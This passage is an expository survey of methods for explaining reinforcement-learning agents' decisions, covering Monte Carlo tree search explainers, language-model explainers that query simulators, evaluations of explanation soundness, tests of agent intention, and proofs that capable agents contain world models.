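Boxes that add four steps to the long route would reduce its value to 4.30, below the short route's 4.68. The agent would then take the short route, as the user wanted, but with a 20% chance of a fall. Singh and colleagues suggest that their explanations could help people steer an agent by changing its surroundings, but they did not test this. Before a program recommends such a change, it should simulate what the agent would do afterwards and show the user that future.

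## Turning search trees and simulations into plain answers

Some agents simulate possible futures before they act, so much of the material for explaining their actions already exists. The best-known method is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which programs use to play board games, plan routes and assign vehicles to passengers. It produces a search tree, which records the continuations the agent simulated and how well they turned out. A tree can contain thousands of simulated runs, too many for a person to read, so researchers have built programs that answer questions about it in ordinary language.

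### How the search works

MCTS starts from the present state and repeats four steps until it runs out of time:

1. Selection: the program moves down the tree, taking the highest-scoring action at each state, until it reaches a state with an action that it has not tried.
2. Expansion: it tries that action and adds the resulting state to the tree.
3. Simulation: it continues from the new state to the end of the run, often with random actions, and adds up the return. Some programs use a neural network's estimate instead.
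4. Backpropagation: it goes back up the tree, adds one to the visit count of every action on the way, and updates each action's average return.

The score in the selection step is

score(s, a) = V(s, a) + C√(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Here V(s, a) is the average return of the simulated runs that took action a in state s. The rest is the same as in RACCER's search for counterfactual states, where N counts visits and C sets how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried. When the search ends, the agent takes the action with the most visits or the highest average return, depending on the program.

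The averages in the tree differ from Q-values because they include runs in which later actions were random or exploratory, whereas Q-values are defined for an agent that follows its policy.

### Rejected actions have the thinnest evidence

An, Baier and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* that Monte Carlo tree search, by design, spends less effort on low-scoring branches. This saves computation, but someone who asks "why not the short route?" is asking about one of those less-explored branches.

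Suppose the robot at the junction plans with MCTS, and each simulated run stays on the route it starts on. With C at 2.8 and exact averages, the formula would divide 1,000 runs into about 988 for the long route and 12 for the short one. A single run of the short route returns either 8.1 or −9, with a standard deviation of 6.84. The average of 12 runs has a standard error of 6.84/√12, or about 2.0, which is larger than the gap of 1.88 that the explanation is supposed to account for.

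An explanation that quotes the tree's figures will also often make the rejected action look worse than it is. If the first simulated run of the short route ends in a fall, the route's average is −9. Its score is still only −1.6 after 1,000 runs, so the search never tries it again. A fall in any of the route's first three runs stops the search from trying the route again within the 1,000. This happens 49% of the time, and the tree then shows an average of at most 2.4 for a route that is really worth 4.68. If the early runs go well instead, the search returns to the route and further runs correct the average.

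Sometimes the choice itself is wrong. If the risk of a fall were 5%, the short route would be worth 7.25 and the robot should take it. At least one search in seven would still reject that route after an early simulated fall.

Real search trees are just as uneven. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) presents an explainer for a system with more than 1,400 games. In one position from Gomoku, a game about getting five stones in a row, the chosen move had 1,111 visits and one of the rejected moves had five. The explainer described the position as balanced, but it also listed 89 of the 221 possible moves as highly likely wins and 84 as highly likely losses. Its template used confident wording even for estimates based on very small samples. One rejected move had an estimated win probability of 100%, most likely because of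 a few lucky games.

Kowalski and colleagues propose recording more during the search. One addition passes proven results up the tree, so the program can identify moves that certainly win or lose. In one game of Connect Four, a move with five visits had a slightly positive average even though the search had already proved that it loses. A proven result needs no more runs to confirm it, but the search can only prove results near the end of a game or in other small problems.

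An explainer needs access to the agent's rule for choosing actions. In one Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe example, the agent passed over a move with a very slightly higher estimated chance of winning because its search had visited that move less often. It would have been false to say that the agent chose the move with the highest estimated chance of winning.

### Checking the tree with logic

An and colleagues designed their 2024 explainer for dispatchers of a transport service that passengers book in advance. When a new request arrives, MCTS assigns it to a vehicle, and the dispatcher may want to know why a closer vehicle didn't get it. The explainer works as follows:

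1. The dispatcher chooses a question template and fills in the blanks, such as the passenger and the vehicle.
2. The program turns the question into formulas in computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about branching futures.
3. It checks the formulas against the states in the search tree and records how badly each state violates them, for example by how many minutes.
4. It puts the results into a text template.

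AG means that a condition holds at every state on every branch. For example, AG(estimated drop-off ≤ latest allowed drop-off) means that the passenger is never late. EF means that a condition holds at some state on at least one branch. For the robot, AG(not fallen) is false on the short route if any simulated run contains a fall.

If the dispatcher asks why the passenger did not go to another vehicle, the program first checks the hard constraints, such as the number of seats. If the alternative breaks none of them, the program compares pick-up and drop-off times. When the dispatcher asks for more detail about an alternative, the program finds the neglected branch and runs a new search from there.

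The checks are exact, but they apply only to the futures in the tree. A danger with a 1% chance of occurring in each run has an 89% chance of not appearing in 12 runs. If it doesn't appear, the formula for safety will be true throughout the branch, and the user could mistake this for a guarantee.

Templates can also mislead even when every number is correct. In one example, the answer reports about 150 simulated futures, an expected delay of 23 minutes on average (range 19 to 27), and a late arrival about 10% of the time. The 23 minutes must be an average over the late cases alone, because the shortest delay is 19. Averaged over all cases, the delay would be about 2.3 minutes. The program also calculates the 10% from the states that the search expanded, so the figure depends partly on which states those were and is not strictly a probability of being late.

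The same answer gives the vehicle's four other stops as the main reason for the delay. The program can count the stops in the tree, but the word "reason" comes from the template. To test whether the stops cause the delay, the program would have to simulate the trip with fewer stops.

In a survey, 82 people rated these answers above a map and a picture of the search tree. But dispatchers can only ask questions that fit the templates, and an expert has to write new templates and formulas for every new application.

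### From free questions to logic queries

*Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets users type whatever they like. A language model sorts each question into one of 26 types or labels it as a general question about the service or the search. For the 26 types, a second prompt with worked examples instructs the model to write a logic query. Ordinary code then evaluates the query on the search tree, and the language model puts the result into words. For general questions, the program looks up passages in a prepared text of about 3,000 words.

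The code can supply three levels of evidence. The simplest is a value from a single node, such as a vehicle's occupancy. The next combines values from several nodes, for example into an average delay. The most complex compares two branches with computation tree logic. The language model chooses what to look up, but it doesn't calculate the answer.

An and colleagues wrote a reference answer for each of 620 questions, asked the system each question three times, and scored its answers with two automatic measures. FactCC estimates whether one text is factually consistent with another, and BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning.

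| System | FactCC, one attempt | FactCC, three attempts | BERTScore, one attempt | BERTScore, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 alone | 26% | 35% | 6% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 with logic queries | 68% | 83% | 87% | 98% |
| GPT-4o alone | 42% | 51% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT with logic queries | 72% | 81% | 88% | 95% |

The logic queries clearly help, and they almost remove the difference between the two language models. But more than a quarter of the answers still failed the consistency check on a single attempt. Similarity scores were higher than consistency scores, so some answers apparently resembled the reference without agreeing with it. Users would be least likely to notice these errors because the answers read well.

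*LogiEx* (2026) extends the approach to conditional questions, such as whether a vehicle would still be the best choice in heavy traffic. It answers them by changing the scenario and running a new search. The paper reports similarity scores up to 7.9 times those of plain language models. The 2025 results contain the same ratio, between 98% and 12%, so a figure like this can reflect a very weak baseline as much as a strong system.

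### Is there enough evidence to answer?

Both systems depend on hand-built question types and formulas. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, published in May, do without the formal logic and give the language model the tree's statistics directly. Their program also checks first whether the tree contains enough evidence:

1. The planner saves its tree at every decision.
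2. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, identifies the type of question and the state, action or path that it concerns.
3. A set of handwritten rules decides whether the saved tree has enough evidence on that state and action.
4. If it doesn't, the planner runs more simulations from that point, without starting the whole search again.
5. The language model writes an answer from the visit counts, average values and risks.

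The researchers tested it on 21 questions about an agent crossing Frozen Lake. The language model identified the right type of question in 18 cases, the right state in 20, the right path in 19 and the right action in only 15. The rules gave the correct decision about the evidence in all 21. That result is encouraging but weak evidence, because the test was small and the rules were handwritten for this kind of problem.

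Lu and colleagues did not test the expansion step separately, reasoning that the earlier steps determine where it starts. But the language model got the action wrong in six of the 21 cases. Such an error could send the new simulations down the wrong branch, and the user would get a well-supported answer to a different question.

They also checked whether the final answers mentioned the agent's action, the user's action and the risk. Fifteen of the 21 answers passed every check. The checks did not test whether the information was correct, and the paper's own sample answer contradicts itself. It says that the agent, which had moved left, rejected moving down because of a high risk of 34.1%, but a few lines later it gives the risk of moving down as 78.4%. The risk of moving left is 58.4%, so the first figure would make moving down the safer choice. The paper criticises this answer for being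 too long and for leaving out an action, but does not mention the contradiction.

The same answer gives average values of −0.733 for left and −0.761 for right as the reason for the choice. Left had 363 visits, so if returns lie between −1 and 1, the standard error of its average could be as high as 0.036, which is more than the 0.028 gap between the two moves. A more accurate answer might be that the moves looked about equally good.

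Statistics like these could replace some of the handwritten rules. For the robot, reducing the 95% margin of error to the size of the 1.88 gap takes about 51 runs of the short route. A program should fix the number of new runs in advance, because if it stops as soon as the gap looks convincing, a lucky or unlucky streak can again decide the answer.

Expanding the tree after the agent has acted also changes the answer from why the agent chose an action to which action is better. Suppose the short route has a 5% risk of a fall, the first simulated run ends in a fall, and the robot takes the long route. New simulations will show that the short route was better, but the robot made its choice using the original tree, which had one run of the short route and an average of −9. A program therefore needs to keep the original tree and show the user which figures the agent had when it acted.

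### Language models that request simulations

Many agents have no search tree, because their policy network picks an action directly. A language model can still explain their choices if it can run a simulator and read the results.

TalkToAgent, the system that Kim and colleagues built for the four water tanks, divides the work among five language-model roles. A coordinator picks a tool for the question, and an explainer describes the resulting graphs in words. If the user asks for a new controller, a coder writes it, an evaluator compares its behaviour with the request, and a debugger suggests corrections. With GPT-4.1, the coordinator extracted every argument correctly, such as the pump, the voltage and the time. The smallest model they tried, GPT-4.1-nano, picked the right tool 89% of the time with examples in its prompt and 85% without.

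Writing a new controller was harder. The researchers made ten requests for new controllers, repeated the test seven times and allowed ten attempts per request. Without the debugger, the coder often repeated the same error until it ran out of attempts. The debugger reduced the number of attempts and failures. The evaluator matters because some of the generated controllers ran without errors but did not do what the user had asked, and simulating them would give a precise answer about the wrong foil.

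The language model also has to interpret vague requests. When the user asks for "more conservative" behaviour, the model chooses the smoothing factor α, and a different value would give a different future. The user should therefore be able to see and change α.

Kim and colleagues judged the final explanations only by reading examples. In the case where opposite pump behaviour helped one tank and harmed another, the simulation shows both changes in water level. The explanation that the tanks are coupled comes from the explainer's prompt, which describes the system and tells the model to relate the results to it. The explanation happens to be right, but the same prompt would encourage the model to find a physical reason for any pattern in the graphs.

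Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, let the language model decide which futures to simulate. Their system, AXIS, explains the actions of vehicles in simulated traffic. Some of these vehicles plan with MCTS, but AXIS never reads their trees. The language model can send the simulator four kinds of query:

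- "add" puts a new vehicle on the road, with a given position and goal.
- "remove" takes a vehicle out from the start.
- "whatif" makes a vehicle carry out a manoeuvre, such as changing lane, at a given time.
- "what" looks up a vehicle's state and action at a given time.

After each query, the program converts the simulated movements and rewards into text. The language model then writes a draft explanation and chooses another query, for up to ten rounds.

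In one scenario, a car changes lane to the left after a second car cuts in front of it and slows down to turn. If the second car is removed, the first stays in its lane. If the second car is present but the first has to stay in its lane, the first car's safety and efficiency scores fall. A third vehicle has no influence. Without a simulator, GPT-4.1 wrongly attributed the lane change to the second car moving ahead and making room. With AXIS, it correctly explained that the first car changed lanes to avoid slowing down.

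The method is based on a psychological theory that people pick causes that correlate with the effect across similar imagined situations. But removing one vehicle at a time can miss a cause. Suppose a patch of ice beside the robot's stairs would cause a fall 20% of the time even without the stairs. If the program removed only the stairs or only the ice, the risk would still be 20% and the robot would still take the long route, so neither would seem to matter even though together they are the reason for it.

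### How well AXIS did

Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on ten traffic scenarios, with up to three questions per scenario and no human participants. Another language model, Claude 3.5, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 against one written by experts. It also tried to predict the vehicle's goal and next action from the explanation. Each table cell gives the result without the simulator, then with AXIS.

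| Language model | Correctness | Goals predicted | Next actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models, by 0.23 to 0.64 points. The judge predicted goals more accurately for four models, but it predicted the next action more accurately for two and less accurately for three. With no explanation, it correctly predicted 56% of goals and 53% of actions, so some explanations did not help it.

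The differences are also uncertain. The percentages are consistent with 22 questions per model, so a rise from 59% to 73% would mean three more correct predictions. The comparison also favours AXIS because, for each question, the researchers used the draft from any round with the best combined score for correctness and preference, while the model without a simulator had only one explanation. Picking the best of several drafts would raise the average even if the simulations added nothing. However, drafts from individual rounds often beat the baseline too, which suggests that this selection doesn't entirely explain the improvement in correctness.

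The judge rated how complete, satisfying, detailed and trustworthy the explanations seemed. This rating rose sharply for DeepSeek-V3, fell for GPT-4.1 and Llama, and hardly changed for the other two. The judge often marked explanations down for lacking exact times and distances, though most people probably wouldn't mind.

AXIS did well on the five scenarios with normal driving and badly on the others. When a vehicle behaved irrationally, the language models mostly ignored it and never requested a simulation in which a vehicle broke the rules. When a building hid a vehicle from view, they either missed it or assumed that all the other vehicles were hidden. The simulator runs only the scenarios that the language model requests, so if the model never requests one without the stairs in the robot example, the results will not show that the stairs matter.

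### How often the reasoning is sound

A language model can also misinterpret correct data. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (2025), Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg measured how often this happens. They gave seven language models a state from Cartpole or Lunar Lander, the agent's action, and scores for how much each feature of the state had influenced that action. The prompt also described the game's physics and common mistakes. It contained no simulated futures, so the models had to predict the action's consequences themselves.

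The researchers compared three ways of producing an explanation:

- Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason step by step and then answer.
- Tree search applies MCTS to drafts of the explanation. The model criticises a draft, rewrites it and scores the result, and the search continues from the most promising draft. The tree contains texts, not the agent's possible futures.
- Fine-tuning trains the model on 500 examples per game. The model o1-preview wrote these explanations, and the researchers checked them.

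They scored each explanation from 0 to 2 for soundness, which means that it describes the action's effects correctly and connects them to the goal. A second score, which they call fidelity, measures whether the explanation mentions the most influential features. That is much narrower than being true of the agent. These are the average soundness scores for Lunar Lander, from 15 states and three runs:

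| Language model | Chain of thought | Tree search | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.39 | 1.57 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.90 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | Not tested |
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | Not tested |

A typical error was to say that an engine corrects a tilt when it makes the tilt worse. Such errors were less common in Cartpole, which has simpler physics. Tree search helped the larger models most, and fine-tuning helped the smaller ones. Adding tree search to the fine-tuned Llama models made them worse.

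The search depended heavily on the model that scored the drafts, because the scores determined which draft the program kept. When DeepSeek-R1 did the scoring for Llama 70B, soundness rose from 1.22 to 1.90. When it only wrote the criticism, soundness rose to 1.27.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and two of them already made almost no errors. Current models would probably find both games easy. But an explanation only had to be plausible to count as sound in this test. Nobody ran the simulation, so "The left engine reduces the tilt, which helps the lander touch down safely" could get full marks even if the lander crashed two seconds later.

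Belouadah and colleagues also tested whether language models can replace human judges. Three models voted on 198 explanations that experts had already scored, and they agreed with the experts on soundness in 76% of cases. A judge that always gave full marks would have agreed in 75%, because the experts had given full marks to 148 of the explanations. The models identified 66% of the unsound explanations but only one of the 12 that were partly sound. They tended to give high marks to fluent texts that were partly right, and sometimes rejected correct ones because of their wording. When the researchers added more explanations with deliberate errors, the models identified 80% of the unsound ones.

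This is a reason to be cautious about AXIS's correctness scores, which come from a single language model. The model had an expert explanation to compare with, which should make judging easier, but nobody checked its scores against human scores.

### Tracing an answer to the simulations

A fluent answer can mix simulation results with the language model's own additions. Suppose the robot's program runs 200 new simulations of each route, and the language model writes: "The robot is cautious. It took the long route because it fell in 41 of 200 simulated runs of the short route, and it never falls on the long one. The stairs are slippery when wet, so if you dry them it will take the short route."

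| Statement | Where it comes from | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| It fell in 41 of 200 runs | Simulation | Count the falls in the saved runs |
| It never falls on the long route | Simulation, but stated too strongly | Say "in 200 runs" instead |
| It chose the long route because of the falls | An inference by the language model | Remove the risk and see whether the choice changes |
| The stairs are slippery when wet | General knowledge or the prompt | Look for it in the simulator's rules |
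| If the stairs are dry, it will take the short route | A prediction by the language model | Run the agent with dry stairs |
| The robot is cautious | The language model's choice of words | No single comparison can show it |

Only the first statement comes straight from the saved runs. Users are most likely to act on the prediction about dry stairs, which needs its own simulation. If the program removes the risk of a fall and the robot then takes the short route, this supports the claim that the robot avoided that route because of the risk, although the stated reason may still differ from the computation that produced the action.

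Language models can also get the simulated numbers wrong, as in the answer with two different risks for the same move. A program can avoid this by inserting the numbers itself, as the 2024 templates do, and leaving only the wording to the language model. It can also attach the relevant runs to each sentence and mark any sentence that has none. A user who doubts that the robot would fall could then open one of the 41 runs and watch it fall.

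## What the explanation assumes about the agent

An explanation can describe simulated outcomes accurately and still be wrong about why the agent acted. Counting the falls in simulated runs of the short route shows how often the robot falls on the stairs, but not whether the risk of falling affected its choice.

### Three meanings of "because it would fall"

The sentence "the robot avoided the stairs because it would fall" can be a claim about the world, about the robot's training, or about what happens inside the robot when it chooses. Each claim needs different evidence:

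| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| World: a robot on the short route falls 20% of the time | Run the route in an accurate simulator, or count real falls |
| Training: falls lowered the return that the robot learned to expect from the short route | Look for falls in the training records and for their penalty in the reward code |
| Representation: something inside the robot stood for a fall when it chose, and influenced the choice | Find that signal in the network, change it, and see whether the robot changes route |

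If someone fits a ramp after training, the robot may still avoid the stairs because of its past falls, even though it would no longer fall. If the stairs were safe throughout training and became slippery only afterwards, the robot would fall, but that can't be why it avoids them. A robot that often fell in training may have learned only to turn away whenever its camera shows a handrail. The falls shaped this habit, but the network doesn't have to represent a fall when the robot turns.

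Rollouts in a simulator support the claim about the world. Reward decomposition, influence predictors and Yau and colleagues' record of expected visits come closer to supporting the claim about training, because they learn from the agent's experience. None of these methods examines the agent's network as it chooses an action.

### Four assumptions and their checks

Comparing futures explains an agent's choice only if four things are true of the agent:

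| Assumption | Check |
|---|---|
| The agent acts on expected return | Estimate each action's return in many states and count how often the agent takes the best one |
| The simulated world matches what the agent learned | Compare the agent's own value estimates with average simulated returns |
| The policy behaves sensibly after a deviation | Run a planner or another trained policy from the same state and see whether it does much better |
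| The named rewards drive the choice | Guarantee the rewarded outcome and see whether the agent changes its behaviour |

An agent may not use Q-values when it acts. In their first experiment, Alabdulkarim and colleagues used an actor-critic agent, which has one part that chooses actions and another that estimates returns. The estimates guide training, but the trained agent can act without them. Its choices will usually agree with the estimates, but when they don't, comparing returns explains an action the agent didn't take. Some agents also act at random part of the time. If a robot picks between two routes at random in 5% of runs, it will take the short one by chance in 2.5% of all runs, and chance is the only true explanation of those choices. Running the policy repeatedly from the same state would reveal this randomness.

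The ramp example shows why a program should compare simulated returns with the agent's own estimates. If the two disagree, either the simulator differs from the world the robot trained in, or the robot learned poor estimates. A record of expected visits could help distinguish these cases, because it would show the falls the robot learned to expect.

Problems after a deviation are harder to notice. Suppose the program forces the robot one step along the short route, where it has rarely been since early training, and the robot turns in circles until the run ends. The return is 0, and the user would conclude that the short route leads nowhere. A planner starting from the same spot would turn back and earn 5.90. The route therefore doesn't cause the return of 0, and the explanation should mention the robot's lack of practice there.

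### Which outcomes an agent intends

The check on rewards comes from a definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024). Under this definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In their example, Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends them to grow.

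If the short route had no risk of a fall either, it would be worth 8.1, more than the long route's 6.56. By this definition, the robot intends to avoid a fall. Suppose the long route also passes the kitchen. Guaranteeing that the short route did too would leave the short route's value at 4.68, so passing the kitchen is only a side effect.

An agent may have several reasons for an action, none of which is enough alone, so Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes that would make the other action as good. They also account for luck. On four days out of five, the robot would have been safe on the short route. Its choice did not prevent a fall on those days, so avoiding one does not count as intended.

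The definition distinguishes avoiding a fall from avoiding the penalty for one. In reward decomposition, the penalty accounts for most of the difference in value between the routes. But removing the penalty would not change the robot's choice, because a fall also prevents it from reaching the goal. "It avoids falls" is therefore less likely to be wrong than "it avoids the penalty for falling".

This first definition depends on the agent's own model of the world, which is hard to inspect. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition, in which someone fixes the outcome in the real environment and observes whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent would act optimally after any such change and prefers one policy to another only when the first earns strictly more.

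They apply the behavioural test to CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When earlier researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on that version, it still headed for the end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did not head for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

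Reward decomposition would not distinguish the two agents. If the coin is the only source of reward, both agents' Q-values consist entirely of coin reward, even though only one agent responds to the coin's position. The coin reward explains why training produced the behaviour, but not what the trained agent is pursuing.

The test works only if the intervention changes the outcome and nothing else. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More likely, GPT-4 refused because the extra sentence made the subject of the text obvious. A gate across the stairs could mislead researchers in the same way, because it prevents falls but also looks unfamiliar. They could compare it with a similar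 gate that does not prevent falls. They would also need to check that the robot can detect the change.

### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes the agent, but researchers usually measure something narrower, often how well predictions drawn from the explanation match the agent's actions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) replaces a neural policy with a readable one, such as a decision tree, and defines fidelity as the percentage of states in which the two policies give the same action. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) compares written explanations with the agent's recorded actions. It also converts the explanations into rules and runs those rules in the agent's training environment. If an explanation left out the stairs, its rules might send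 the robot along the short route, and the lower return would reveal the omission.

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another common test, which removes the features or states that an explanation identifies as critical. The more the agent's performance drops, the higher the explanation's fidelity. Removing the same amount of supposedly unimportant material should make little difference. This comparison is necessary because removing part of a camera image may confuse the robot regardless of what that part showed.

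Alabdulkarim and colleagues train influence predictors alongside the agent. They tested these predictors by using them to predict the agent's actions in a grid world. For each action, they added the influence of the positive sources and subtracted the influence of the negative ones, then predicted that the agent would take the action with the highest total. At the junction, with a discount factor of 0.9, the long route gets 6.56 − 5.21 = 1.35 and the short route gets 6.48 − 6.43 = 0.05, so the method correctly predicts the long route. They also trained a classifier to predict the agent's actions from the same influences.

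| Prediction method | Agreement with the policy |
|---|---|
| Direct sum | 72% |
| Trained classifier | 76% |
| Direct sum, in states where at least one influence exceeds 0.1 | 83% |

The states in the last row, which the researchers call critical, cover at least 20% of the environment. With higher thresholds, agreement rises above 90%, which is encouraging because people are most likely to ask about places where a danger or a goal is near. But over the whole environment, the direct sum gets more than a quarter of the actions wrong. The researchers suggest that the policy and the predictors are both less reliable in the less critical states because the agent rarely visited them. They don't report how well a simple baseline would do, such as always predicting the agent's most common action.

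Agreement also cannot show which influence matters. In states where the goal's influence was at least 0.2, the goal predictor alone matched the policy every time. An explanation that also mentioned a danger in those states would still score perfectly on agreement, even if the danger made no difference to the agent.

In Crafter, Alabdulkarim and colleagues instead measured how close the signed sum of the predictors' values came to the agent's own value estimates. The typical error was 3.13% over nine test runs, which used one trained agent on one map with different starting positions. This is good evidence that the predictors' values add up to the right total along the agent's usual path, but weaker evidence about foils, which take the agent off that path. A correct total also doesn't show that each value is correct, because different sets of values can have the same sum.

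### Predicting an agent without describing it

Even perfect agreement would not show how the agent decides, because a model-free agent may run no simulation. A Q-learning robot at the junction only compares two numbers, so a rollout can correctly predict every step that follows even though the robot never computed those steps. "On the short route, the robot would fall in one run out of five" is an accurate description of the rollout, but the rollout cannot support the claim that "the robot foresaw that it might fall."

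Some model-free agents do plan internally, and researchers can test for it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing four boxes onto four targets. They looked for a plan in three ways:

1. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read the network's internal activity, to predict whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto each square. Other probes predicted where it would push the boxes. These probes did far better than ones that saw only the board, so the network itself contained information about the agent's future moves.
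2. They made the agent stand still for five steps before it acted. The probes' predictions improved during the wait, as they should if the agent was refining a plan. In some puzzles, the decoded plan first followed a tempting route that would not work, then changed to a longer one.
3. They edited the plan. In specially built levels, the agent could choose between a short path and a long one, and normally took the short one. The researchers added the signal for "never step here" along the short path and a signal pointing towards the long one.

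After edits to its network, the agent solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer was edited. With random signals of similar strength, it did so in 28% to 34% of cases. Similar edits made the agent push a box the long way round in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random signals.

The edits are the strongest evidence, because a probe can find information that the agent never uses. To show in the same way that the robot represents a fall, researchers would have to find a signal for falling, remove it, and see the robot take the short route. But the Sokoban agent's network repeats its computation several times before each move and has a memory laid out like the board, which may make planning easier to learn. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a second type of network and a second game, but they leave open whether a generic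 agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### When an agent must contain a world model

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent competent at a rich enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. The proof extracts these predictions from the agent's choices, without looking at its network.

Suppose the robot can get up after a fall and try again, and someone wants to extract its estimate of the risk on the stairs. The method works as follows:

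1. The researcher gives the robot a goal with two incompatible ways to succeed. It can turn left first and then fall at most k times in 100 passes, or turn right first and then fall more than k times.
2. The robot's first turn commits it to one of these. A competent robot picks the one that is more likely to succeed.
3. The researcher repeats the question for every k from 0 to 100 and notes where the robot's choice switches.

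If the risk is 20%, an optimal robot turns right when k is 19 or less and left when k is 20 or more. The switch shows that its choices depend on a risk of about 20%. An observer can infer this from the first turn, without counting falls.

The theorem has several conditions. The environment must have a finite number of states, its rules must not change over time, and the agent must be able to reach every state from every other. The agent must have at least two actions, see the complete state, accept different goals, and always make the same choice in the same situation. Finally, for every goal with up to n steps in sequence, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the extracted probability is then at most

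√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

An agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 misestimates a 20% risk by at most 6 percentage points. For a 1% risk, the limit is 1.5 points, which is larger than the risk itself. A generally competent agent may therefore have learned nothing about a rare danger.

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent doesn't need a world model for goals that concern only the next step. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, gives the example of a thermostat, which switches the heating on or off at a set point and doesn't need to predict anything.

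Real agents fail at some goals, so Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents its guarantee doesn't cover. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, these agents failed completely at some goals but did well on average. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves results for agents that do well only on average and act partly at random. The proofs treat predictions as bets. Suppose the better of two bets succeeds 70% of the time and the other 30%. An agent that picks the worse bet with probability w loses a fraction 0.4w/0.7 of the best possible success rate. If it loses only 5%, w is 8.75%, so its choices must mostly reflect which outcome is more likely.

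Nayebi also covers agents that see only part of their environment, a case that Richens and colleagues had left open. Suppose the stairs look the same on two days, but on one day the robot has just passed a cleaner with a mop. If a fall is likely that day and unlikely on the other, the memory of a robot that bets well must distinguish the two days. A single bet on whether the robot will fall shows only which outcome is more likely, so it cannot distinguish a 20% risk from a 24% one. Having the robot choose between a bet on the fall and lotteries with different odds can recover the probability. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the root-mean-square error is at most five percentage points.

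*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) reaches a similar result for agents that act at random, and requires a narrower range of goals than Richens and colleagues did. The goals still refer to the true state of the world, even when the agent cannot observe that state.

Nayebi also proves that even a perfect model of this kind cannot, in general, determine what would have happened on a particular day. Yang and colleagues found the same difficulty with recordings.

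### What the theorem implies for a narrow agent

The robot at the junction has one goal, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it. The robot also fails another of the theorem's conditions, because a fall ends the run and it cannot reach any other state afterwards. Its choice reveals very little about what it has learned, because the long route is better for any risk of falling above 9%. A robot that always takes that route could have learned a risk of 10%, 20% or 90%, or it could have learned no estimate of the risk at all. According to Nayebi, no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions that its goals never test.

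Narrow agents can have world models. DreamerV3 has one by design, and the Sokoban agent learned to plan although it trained only on Sokoban. But good performance on one task is not enough to infer a world model, so a program that explains a narrow agent needs direct evidence of one from the agent's network.

The theorem is more useful for a household robot that follows many different multi-step instructions. Richens and colleagues point out that their method recovers an agent's model of the world, even a wrong one, if the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. Someone could use the method to extract the robot's estimate of the risk on the stairs and compare it with the simulator's, which would test whether the simulated world matches what the robot learned. This would still not show that the robot used the estimate when it turned. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the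 theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

### Whether stated reasoning matches the decision

An agent built on a language model can write out its reasoning before it acts. Two studies from 2026 tested whether this reasoning is a direct record of how the agent decided.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is the right choice about 13% of the time. They used Qwen3-8B, a language model that can answer directly or reason first. A version trained to answer directly scored 0.620 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives both choices equal weight. When the original model reasoned first, it scored 0.536. It also missed 58% of the moments when it should have spoken, while the trained version missed 8%.

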